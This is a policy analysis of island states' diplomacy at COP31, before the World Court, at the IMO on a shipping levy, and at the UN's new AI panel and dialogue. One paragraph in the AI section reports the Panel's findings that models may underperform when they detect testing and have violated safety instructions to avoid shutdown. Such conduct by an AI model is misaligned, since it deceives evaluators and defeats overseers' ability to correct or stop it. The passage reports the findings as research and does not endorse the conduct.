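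Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the main opponents of naming fossil fuels were Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia. One of the 22, Comoros, also belongs to AOSIS. The Saudi negotiator argued that Arab nations had produced less than 2% of historical emissions, so the rich industrialised countries should bear most of the responsibility. Saudi Arabia wanted the pact to promote carbon capture instead. This technology traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories, and would let countries keep burning oil and gas.

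War in the Middle East had made the Saudi government more dependent on oil. The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP31 failure* reports that oil supplied 52% of government revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the International Monetary Fund expected the economy to shrink by 3.3% that year. Anna Jacobs, a security analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute, was not surprised that the kingdom resisted harder than before.

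Negotiators from several regions also complained that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidencies, while a negotiator from a small island state had a promised meeting repeatedly cancelled. The Turkish presidency replied that it gave no country preferential treatment. Both accounts appear in *Oil States Hijacked COP31*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

Germany brought together island states and other members of the High Ambition Coalition to write to the presidencies. Their letter said any deal had to mention the transition away from fossil fuels, and about 130 countries backed it, according to NDTV. Chatterjee and Kung dispute that figure, counting more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support including the fossil fuel roadmap.

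The two numbers add up to more than the 198 parties, so some governments must have been counted on both sides. This may be partly because a country could agree to repeat the Dubai wording and still oppose the roadmap, a voluntary Brazilian initiative. Some governments probably also disagreed with their own groups.

The presidencies released their final draft early on Sunday 22 November. It reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal but acknowledged that the world would overshoot it. It also called for billions of tonnes of carbon capture and for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035, but it referred to the Dubai agreement only indirectly.

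Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that an earlier draft linked the electricity target to faster growth in renewables, but that the final one did not. Coal and gas still generate about half of the world's electricity, so without that link countries could have moved towards the target by burning more of both.

### Who refused the pact

Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, told the closing plenary that the EU would not endorse a pact that did not mention fossil fuels. Others that objected included the UK, Norway, Canada, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the COP, ruled that there was no consensus, and the longest COP so far ended about two days late.

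Global Voices, an international news site, counts nearly 40 objectors. If that includes all 27 EU members, only about a dozen other countries objected. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says more than 130 parties refused to adopt the text. That figure almost certainly comes from the letter, and many governments that wanted better wording did not object in the plenary.

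Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, lead negotiator for the Marshall Islands, said that accepting the text would be "a betrayal to the Marshallese people". She objected to fossil fuel interests shaping the response to overshoot and to the lack of money. She said her country's partners had come "with empty hands" and offered it "next to nothing" in two weeks, as Ganivatu (2026) reports in *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31*. Those partners included the EU, her main ally on the text.

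AOSIS did not object as a bloc. Its closing statement, which the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color covered, explained that many members could not support the text because it offered no urgent route back below 1.5°C and no guaranteed means of getting there. The group named six things that the draft had failed to set out clearly enough:

- the transition away from fossil fuels agreed in Dubai, with faster cuts in methane
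- a clear process for tripling adaptation finance by 2035
- recognition of the IPCC as the best available science, with a date for its next full assessment
- a guarantee that electrification would use clean energy
- equal treatment of work on oceans and work on mountains
- recognition of the World Court's opinion on climate obligations

AOSIS criticised the transition wording in Dubai as too narrow, but by 2026 that wording was first on its list of things to save.

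### What passed without the pact

Despite the collapse, delegates finished negotiating most of the 160 agenda items, according to the Economic Times, as cited in Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). Several of the results were modest, though, and some talks ended without a decision.

| Subject | Result in Antalya |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | A technical task force will continue work on 59 indicators of progress |
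| Finance | A two-year work programme, with reviews in November 2027 and November 2028 but no new money |
| Technology | UNEP will host the centre that gives developing countries technical support, for an initial five years |
| Just transition, which aims to protect workers and communities as economies move away from fossil fuels | The work programme continues until November 2029, but governments did not settle how a new mechanism will operate |
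| Emission cuts | No decision to extend the work programme |
| National climate pledges | No agreement on guidance |
| How the talks take decisions | No agreement |

Under draft rule 16, the last three items automatically go onto the 2027 agenda. The separate decisions therefore gave the islands some help with adaptation and technology but did almost nothing to reduce the emissions that threaten them.

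The pact's opponents, by refusing it, gave up a joint statement on limiting overshoot, calls for action on methane, forests and oceans, and measures that would have made climate finance easier for countries to obtain. AOSIS valued the ocean and finance provisions enough to try to rescue them.

The harm from rejecting the pact was harder to judge on adaptation finance, which mattered greatly to African countries. The target from Belém survives, but governments have not agreed on the sum they are meant to triple. If they start from the $40 billion agreed in Glasgow, developed countries would have to provide $120 billion a year by 2035, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia to Pick Up the Pieces*. But the African Group complained that the rejected pact did not give a clear baseline either, Mail & Guardian reported. Adopting it would have added political support for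 the target without settling how much anyone owed.

### The absence of the United States

The United States sent no delegation to Belém or Antalya. President Donald Trump had begun withdrawing it from the Paris Agreement in 2025, and his government reversed many of the country's climate policies.

Several negotiators told Reuters that the American absence strengthened Saudi Arabia's negotiating position. At earlier COPs, the United States and China had often worked out compromises that other governments could accept. Grace Fu, Singapore's environment minister, said that the limits of the discussion had become less clear without one or two major players to set them.

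That is plausible, but it assumes the American delegation would have cooperated. During Trump's first term, the United States sided with Saudi Arabia in the Katowice dispute over the IPCC's report. A delegation from his second administration might well have joined the opposition to naming fossil fuels, so its absence may have removed a possible objector as well as a possible mediator.

The loss of American money is easier to establish. The United States had already left the loss and damage fund's board, and in Antalya developing countries demanded finance mainly from the EU. Global Voices cites reports that Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, declared talks on new finance "dead in the water" before negotiations began. In 2022, the EU offered a fund to win vulnerable countries' support on emissions. It had much less to offer them in 2026, which may help explain why some of them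 resisted its demands on fossil fuels.

### Consensus from both sides

In Antalya, the exporters used the consensus rule to keep fossil fuels out of the draft, and the EU, several islands and their allies used it to stop the draft from being adopted.

The exporters could do this early and mostly in private. A presidency has to write a text it expects everyone to accept, so a firm threat can get a phrase removed before the plenary starts. Saudi Arabia did not need to object on the final day because the draft no longer contained the phrase it opposed. The islands then had to choose between accepting the weaker text and publicly breaking the consensus.

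That order of events also affected who took the blame. Hindustan Times reported that India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said the group had reservations about the pact but was ready to move forward, and urged others to uphold consensus. Chatterjee and Kung blame the collapse on the EU's brinkmanship, while O'Brien said oil states had "hijacked" the conference. Neither side would give way, but only the EU and its allies were asking for something governments had already agreed to in 2023.

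The rule did protect the objecting islands. In Dubai, the president had adopted a text without them, but Kurum could hardly ignore a group that included the entire EU. A president can override a single country, as Bolivia's defeat in Cancún shows, although Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*, an AFP report, says just one country can block agreement. Had the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu been the only objectors in Antalya, they would have had much less reason to expect Kurum to give way.

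Al Gore, the former American vice-president, called it "literally insane" that Saudi Arabia, a leading oil exporter, had a de facto veto. But a vote might not have helped the islands. A two-thirds majority of the parties is about 130 votes, and a proposal to name fossil fuels would have come close to passing if every country that reportedly backed the letter had voted for it. The Arab countries and Russia could not have blocked it by themselves, but a few absences or changes of mind among its supporters could have.

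In a vote, the weak text might have passed more easily. The nearly 40 objectors were far fewer than a third of the parties, so the pact would have had its majority if most of the others had voted for it. But an unknown number of the countries that stayed silent might have voted against it. The outcome would also have depended on which text the presidency put to the vote, and Saudi Arabia reportedly had better access to the presidency than the islands did.

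Overall, consensus is still more useful to the exporters than to the islands. The exporters wanted governments to say nothing about fossil fuels, and either the draft or its rejection gave them that. The islands could not use their veto to get a stronger text.

### Whether no deal was better

Supporters of the refusal argue that vulnerable countries had accepted weakened agreements for years and had to stop at some point. In its joint declaration, the EU rejected the idea that consensus justifies a weak outcome. Ana Aguilar, Panama's chief negotiator, said the text weakened language from earlier decisions. Governments often defend a position at a COP by citing earlier agreements, so a pact that replaced "fossil fuels" with vaguer words could have helped the exporters in later talks.

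This argument has limits. The Dubai decision would have remained in force even if governments had adopted the pact, because leaving out a phrase does not repeal it. Refusing the pact also did not oblige anyone to burn less coal, oil or gas.

Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its faults because they feared losing the political support it gave to adaptation finance. Some critics suspected the EU of using fossil fuels as a "smokescreen" to avoid paying more. Jasper Inventor, who led Greenpeace's delegation, said the objectors had stopped a bad deal, but that leaving without a deal was still a failure for communities on the front line.

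Refusing was probably the better choice for the islands. The pact offered them no new money and no clear baseline for adaptation finance, and its wording on carbon capture and electricity could have helped governments justify burning more fossil fuels. Countries that cared more about political support for adaptation than about the fossil fuel wording had a stronger case for accepting it.

AOSIS wants to recover the useful parts of the pact by the end of 2027, including the commitment to triple adaptation finance, easier access to climate funds and the work on oceans. Ethiopia will host the next COP in Addis Ababa that year, and AOSIS has promised to help the current and incoming presidencies get these measures adopted.

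## Forums that vote: the World Court opinion and the shipping levy

A proposal to name fossil fuels might have come close to a two-thirds majority in Antalya, but the climate talks do not vote on such proposals. Island states have also taken their case to UN bodies that do vote. They used the General Assembly to obtain a World Court opinion on what governments owe them. They asked the UN's shipping agency for a charge on ships' emissions, but ships were still not paying one in December 2026.

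### From Port Vila to The Hague

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), or World Court, is the UN's main court. It can hear a lawsuit between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, so a large emitter can usually avoid being sued there over climate change. No state has to consent to an advisory opinion, in which the judges answer a legal question from a UN body. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question, and the Assembly can authorise other UN bodies to ask about matters within their own work. A single government cannot ask, so Vanuatu needed the Assembly to do so. Every member of the Assembly has one vote and none has a veto.

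The idea came from 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Port Vila, Vanuatu, who began lobbying Pacific governments in 2019. Vanuatu took it up in 2021 and led an 18-month diplomatic campaign, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling, defying US and petrostates*. More than 130 states supported the request, and the Assembly approved it unanimously in March 2023. With that much support, an opponent that forced a vote would have lost and drawn attention to itself.

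The Assembly asked what duties states have to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow when they cause significant harm to it. *The World's Top Court Has Spoken Unequivocally on States' Climate Change Obligations* reproduces the second part of the question, in which Vanuatu had singled out small island developing states as an example of those harmed. Ninety-six states and 11 international organisations took part in the proceedings, more than in any earlier advisory case.

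Other island states obtained an advisory opinion without going through the Assembly. In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. A treaty can authorise a body to put questions to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, so the commission needed only its own members' agreement to ask for an opinion. In May 2024 the tribunal advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the sea, and that parties to the UN's law of the sea convention must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them.

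### What the Court said

The ICJ delivered its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. High-emitting countries had argued that the climate treaties alone determined what states must do and what happens if they fail. The Court rejected this argument, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes. States also have a duty under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all of them, to prevent significant harm to the environment beyond their borders, and this duty continues even if they leave the Paris Agreement.

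States owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* (2025). A government can therefore object to a breach even if the breach has not damaged its own territory.

IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action* (2025) reports that the judges treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal that parties to the Paris Agreement have agreed on, and observed that even this much warming is not safe. The treaty's text refers only to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C, but the Court relied on later COP decisions in which governments had resolved to aim for that limit. It also found that governments do not have complete freedom in setting their national pledges, which together must be capable of meeting the limit. The islands had often settled for wording in COP decisions when they could not get firmer commitments, and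 some of that wording now had legal weight.

A state that breaches its duties must stop the wrongful conduct, guarantee not to repeat it and make reparation for the harm. A government can breach its duties through how it handles fossil fuels, including the production it licenses and the subsidies it pays. The exclusion of liability that the United States obtained in Paris does not prevent such claims.

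Reparation is still hard to obtain. A claimant has to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a particular state's wrongful acts and the claimant's losses. The Court held that climate science can make it possible to prove such a link, but left the proof to individual cases. AOSIS had designed its 1991 insurance pool so that islands would never have to prove that link.

The Court also said that a state does not necessarily lose its statehood when it loses territory to climate change, which may matter as much to low-lying states as reparation. A submerged country might therefore keep its seat in the UN.

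### What a non-binding opinion can do

No government has to obey an advisory opinion, and no UN body can enforce one. But a national judge can cite one as an authoritative account of international law instead of working out the rules from many treaties. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* predicts that the World Court's opinion will strengthen the basis for lawsuits over climate damage, although Hausfeld is a law firm that brings claims and has an interest in that outcome. A claimant still needs a court with jurisdiction over the defendant.

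Delegates can also cite the opinion in negotiations to answer anyone who says that climate targets are purely voluntary, but they cannot make other governments accept that answer. AOSIS wanted the Antalya cover text to recognise the opinion clearly, and the final draft did not.

Vanuatu returned to the Assembly for a political endorsement of the opinion. On 20 May 2026 the members rejected two proposed amendments and adopted a resolution that called the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" (IISD, *UN initiates follow-up to ICJ opinion on climate change*, 2026). In it they repeated the Court's findings on 1.5°C, reparation and statehood, and asked the UN secretary-general for a report in 2027 (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026).

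The United States had lobbied against the resolution, but only seven other states joined it in voting no, while 141 voted in favour and 28 abstained. SDG News' *Climate Governance Is Expanding* (2026) lists the seven as Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Yemen and Liberia. Janine Coye-Felson of Belize, speaking for AOSIS, called the vote a defining moment for international law.

Vanuatu had made concessions to win this majority. Large emitters had pressed for weaker wording, and France 24's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* (2026) describes the adopted text as toned down. In 2023 the Assembly had agreed unanimously to ask the court for an opinion, but 36 governments would not endorse the opinion it gave.

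### A price on every tonne

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, writes the rules for ships on international routes. These ships produce about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and governments' pledges under the Paris Agreement don't cover their emissions. The IMO prefers consensus, but its members can amend the treaty on pollution from ships by a two-thirds vote. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, expected a shipping measure to have "much more teeth than we could get in the UNFCCC process".

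In 2023 the members of the International Maritime Organization unanimously set a goal of net zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050, and then had to agree on how to enforce it. The Marshall Islands and other Pacific states wanted shipowners to pay a levy on every tonne of greenhouse gas they emitted. The levy would push owners towards cleaner fuels and raise money, some of which developing countries hoped to spend on climate needs outside shipping.

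Besides the harm it faces, the Marshall Islands had a source of influence at the IMO that it lacked at the COPs. It runs one of the world's largest ship registries, so a good share of the fleet the rule would cover sails under its flag.

Late in 2024, 47 countries and the EU proposed a shipping levy, and by the decisive session in April 2025 more than 60 states supported the idea, according to *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025). Even the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, was in favour. But the supporters differed widely on the price. The shipowners suggested $20 a tonne and the EU $100, while the Pacific states wanted at least $150.

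China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those opposed to the levy. They wanted to limit the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy from ships' fuel, and to let owners who missed the limit buy credits. Opponents argued that the levy would hurt developing countries' exports and raise food prices.

The UN's trade agency had examined both kinds of measure for the IMO and found that every option would reduce global economic output somewhat. A levy of $150 to $300 with a separate fuel standard would reduce it least, provided some of the money went to island states and the least developed countries. Brazil called the results "nonsensical".

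Gabbatiss cites an analysis by the Swiss Commodity Trading Association, which thought the levy's supporters probably had enough votes to win. The margin would have been narrow. About 103 states took part in the vote that April, and if all of them had voted yes or no, a two-thirds majority would have required 69. The supporters never put the levy to a vote because governments preferred a broader agreement. The levy was already gone from the chair's draft when the session opened.

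### The compromise of April 2025

Negotiators instead built on a proposal from Singapore and produced the Net-Zero Framework, which set two limits on fuel emissions intensity. In 2028 the easier limit would be 4% below ordinary fuel and the harder one 17% below. By 2035 they would tighten to 30% and 43% below. Shipowners would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier limit and $100 for each tonne between the two.

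A ship that kept burning ordinary fuel in 2028 would owe $1,520 for the four tonnes above the easier limit and $1,300 for the 13 tonnes between the limits, out of every 100 tonnes it emitted. The average charge would be about $28 a tonne, less than a fifth of what the Pacific states had asked for. If the owner did not change fuel and prices stayed the same, tighter limits would raise the average to $127 by 2035, closer to the Pacific states' request.

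Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the charges to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, mainly for use within shipping. They estimated that the framework would cut emissions to only 10% below 2008 levels by 2030, short of the 20% minimum in the IMO's own strategy.

Saudi Arabia, supported by other oil exporters, called for a vote on 11 April 2025 and lost by 63 to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted with the majority. The United States had walked out of the talks earlier in the week. Gabbatiss and the Solomon Islands Government count 25 abstentions, but CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) gives a total of 103 participants, which would mean 24.

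The abstainers included Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Palau, Seychelles, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. RNZ's *Pacific leaders disappointed at global shipping emissions deal* (2025) quotes Simon Kofe, Tuvalu's transport minister, as saying "we will not negotiate away our future". The text had a comfortable majority, so these states could protest by abstaining without endangering it.

The Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Immigration says the country was one of only two Pacific island states to approve the framework. The ministry also wants compensation for higher freight costs. Remote islands suffer from warming, and because they import much of what they need by sea, they would also pay any charge that shipowners passed on.

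### The vote to adjourn

The April vote approved only a draft. To make it law, governments had to adopt it at a special session in London from 14 to 17 October 2025. The United States set out to stop them. On 12 August four members of President Trump's cabinet published the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025), whose full title refers to "defeating" the framework. The administration threatened states that supported the framework with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions.

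On the last day, Singapore proposed adjourning the session for a year, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on the motion. It passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions (Schuler, 2025, *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*).

The voting thresholds favoured delay, because adoption required two-thirds of the votes but the motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority, as ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* explains. If five of the 57 states that voted to adjourn had changed sides, the motion would have failed, but the framework's supporters would still have needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it.

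Many governments that had approved the draft in April now voted to postpone it. A Climate Home report reposted by Little Bunker (2025) lists China, India, Colombia and Kenya, along with four countries that depend on income from their ship registries: Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis are also members of AOSIS. Greece and Cyprus abstained, although the EU supported the framework.

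American threats probably swayed some of the smaller states, since a country's ship registry can lose customers if Washington penalises ships under that country's flag. The threats explain less about China, which could resist them far more easily and had wanted a weaker scheme from the start.

### A weaker outline in December 2026

For much of 2026, adoption still looked possible. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at a session that ended on 1 May, and Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, declared the talks "back on track". After further talks in September, The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money.

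The IMO had reserved 4 December for the adjourned session. Its environment committee instead extended its own meeting into that day, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), and governments never voted on adoption. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports Dominguez as saying that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and compliance checks.

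He had a point, because the rules would depend on governments to enforce them against ships under their own flags. But his approach protected the opponents much as the consensus rule does at a COP. If the September estimate was right, a minority of less than a third had blocked the framework.

Delegates approved an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes its main changes:

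- A single limit on fuel emissions would replace the two limits and split into two at some later date. The outline gives neither the date nor the new targets.
- Shipowners who missed the limit could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. They could even earn a return. The idea came from a group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq.
- Ships would not have to comply until 2030.

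A delegate told Carbon Brief that under the investment option, small island states would be "the last to benefit" because owners would choose the projects that paid best. Tonga recorded its "fundamental concern" and warned that the outline postponed the main disputes.

Governments will negotiate the new text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October at the earliest. Pacific states that abstained on the framework because they considered it too weak are now trying to save it. They have warned that more delay or a weaker text would threaten the framework's credibility, according to Islands Business' *Pacific warns IMO against weakening shipping climate framework* (2026).

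### Why one majority lasted longer

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, May 2026: endorse the Court's opinion | 141 | 8 | 28 |
| IMO, April 2025: approve the Net-Zero Framework | 63 | 16 | 24 or 25 |
| IMO, October 2025: adjourn its adoption for a year | 57 | 49 | 21 |

The United States opposed the islands in both forums but succeeded only on the shipping levy, probably mainly because of cost. A government that voted for the Assembly's resolution did not have to collect a fee, raise freight prices or change a law. The shipping framework would have charged shipowners billions of dollars a year and reduced demand for oil, so its opponents had good reason to lobby hard and make threats. Opponents of a measure can press each government in a voting majority separately.

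The number of votes also mattered. Vanuatu needed the Assembly's support only once, in March 2023, and after that the decision lay with judges, whom no government could threaten with tariffs. Supporters of the shipping charge had to win a vote in April 2025 and then keep their majority until October, which gave the United States six months to break it up.

At the IMO, voting prevented Saudi Arabia and its allies from blocking the April text. But the islands gave up the levy to win over larger states, several of which then voted for delay anyway.

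After the December session, Kofe said Tuvalu was ready to "bring the fight elsewhere" and named the ICJ and the law of the sea tribunal, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Tuvalu would need a UN body to request another ICJ opinion. It could reach the tribunal more easily, through the commission it helped to found. Either court could advise that governments have a duty to regulate emissions from ships, but only the IMO's members can set the charge.

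## The UN's AI panel and dialogue, and the agreements made outside them

The UN General Assembly, which had sent Vanuatu's climate question to the World Court, created two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) on 26 August 2025: a scientific panel, and a yearly dialogue among governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It adopted the resolution without a vote. Neither body can limit what AI developers do, and the governments and firms that hold most of the technology have made their own arrangements.

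### Who makes frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems that learn patterns from huge amounts of text, images and computer code. One model can hold a conversation, write software and work through mathematics problems. Developers now build such models into agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a handful of firms have done it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the Assembly created, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

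Other governments cannot easily catch up, because one company holds at least 80% of the market at each of several steps in making the chips. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips used for AI.

Most countries therefore use AI that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and a foreign supplier can cut them off. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model, which also means the developer can no longer stop people from misusing it.

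### What the Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets the rules for both bodies. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The secretary-general recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The first 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a UN press release on EIN Presswire.

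Because of the nationality limit, the United States and China have only two members each, together a tenth of the Panel, although they hold nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest clusters. Three members come from AOSIS countries (Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore) and four from least developed countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda). These seven may know more than their colleagues about how AI works in poorer or smaller countries, but they cannot negotiate for those countries.

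The Assembly asked the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year, so the Panel can describe a danger but is not supposed to recommend a limit. Its mandate also excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons. The island states had already proposed a number for scientists to test when the expert review behind the 1.5°C goal began, whereas resolution 79/325 contains no proposed limit for the Panel to assess.

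The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for governments to adopt decisions at the meeting.

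The Assembly also provided no new money, so the UN has to support both bodies within its existing resources. Travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. This matters to small states, whose delegations already had too few people to follow every meeting at a COP.

### The Panel's first findings

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. The United Nations (2026) announced that the Panel's first full report is due in 2027. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist.

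The report's main warning is that AI is improving faster than anyone can test or govern it. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become three to eight times as long from one yearly report to the next. The Panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

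Outsiders can check little of what AI developers claim. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some developers restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves, and there is no standard test or outside verification.

Testing is also difficult because some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then score lower than they could, which would hide dangerous abilities. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the Panel also reports growing evidence of agents violating instructions and says that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

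Countries without AI industries also face other harms. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little written material to train on. Safeguards designed for a developer's home market may miss an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

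Better language data and local testing might correct that translation, but a limit on the most powerful models would not. A government worried about such errors therefore has good reason to ask for skills and equipment before limits. The danger of losing control of a frontier model is different, because local expertise in Eritrea would not change how a company in California trains its models.

The Panel acknowledges that its report leaves large gaps. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The Panel says AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but that the size of this risk is poorly understood. It found over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but little evidence about how well they work.

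Countries also lack comparable standards for evaluating models. In the climate talks, scientists could tell delegates roughly how much carbon dioxide each temperature limit allowed. A government that wanted to propose a limit on AI capabilities would have no agreed scale for measuring them.

### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Tammsaar said beforehand that the meeting should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments drew up the UN Charter.

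The meeting's main product was the co-chairs' summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that it includes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can help to build and govern AI as well as use it. López and Tammsaar observed "emerging convergence" in four areas, which an abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

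- AI offers great benefits if countries weigh them against the risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

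Few governments, if any, would object to any of these. They are the co-chairs' observations, and delegations did not have to approve them. When the International Court of Justice interpreted the climate treaties in 2025, it gave weight to COP wording on 1.5°C because governments had adopted it. A co-chairs' summary would be much weaker evidence of what states had accepted.

According to an unofficial UN transcript, a speaker on the second day recalled that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. These come closer to a rule for developers than anything in the four areas of convergence.

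Delegates also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts to govern AI without creating a global regulator. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, describes Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. Each country could keep its own laws, but its regulators could understand warnings from other countries. The proposal is modest and probably achievable, and common risk categories would give later negotiators some of the vocabulary they now lack.

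### What governments without AI industries asked for

The UN spent six months before the meeting asking governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their priorities, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The ranking covers all governments that responded, so it does not show what poor or small states wanted. It also does not mean that governments dismissed safety. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) argues that each depends on the other. A country whose regulators cannot evaluate a frontier model may miss a danger, and other countries then face the consequences too.

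The statements made in Geneva are nevertheless consistent with the ranking. The G77, to which most AOSIS members belong, did not mention human rights in its statement, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, finds that the statements said very little about where governments could prevent AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The recurring theme that might produce commitments was universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it.

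Caribbean governments made similar requests at home and in New York. In September 2026 Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, called for global AI projects to include small island states from the start. He warned that access to the technology would be of little value without the capacity to use it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, addressed the General Assembly on 25 September. He said access to AI requires computing power, data, research, skills, energy and investment, and that developing countries should have a voice in how others develop and use the technology. SKN Pulse's *THE NEXT GREAT DIVIDE MUST NOT BE DIGITAL* (2026), which reports the speech, mentions no request for limits on frontier models.

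Three months earlier, Barbados, Jamaica and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had sent delegations to a regional summit on AI ethics in the Dominican Republic. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* reports that participants adopted a declaration in favour of human-centred AI and a plan for 2026 and 2027. A few Caribbean examples do not represent the Pacific islands, the LDC Group or AOSIS as a whole. But these governments were asking mainly to share in the technology, whereas in the climate talks the islands were responding to the harm that rising seas imposed on them.

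The two kinds of demand can conflict. A government that hopes for cheap access to a company's models, or for a data centre, has a reason not to offend the company or its home country. On climate, the G77 was similarly divided between members that wanted emission cuts and members that wanted room for their economies to grow.

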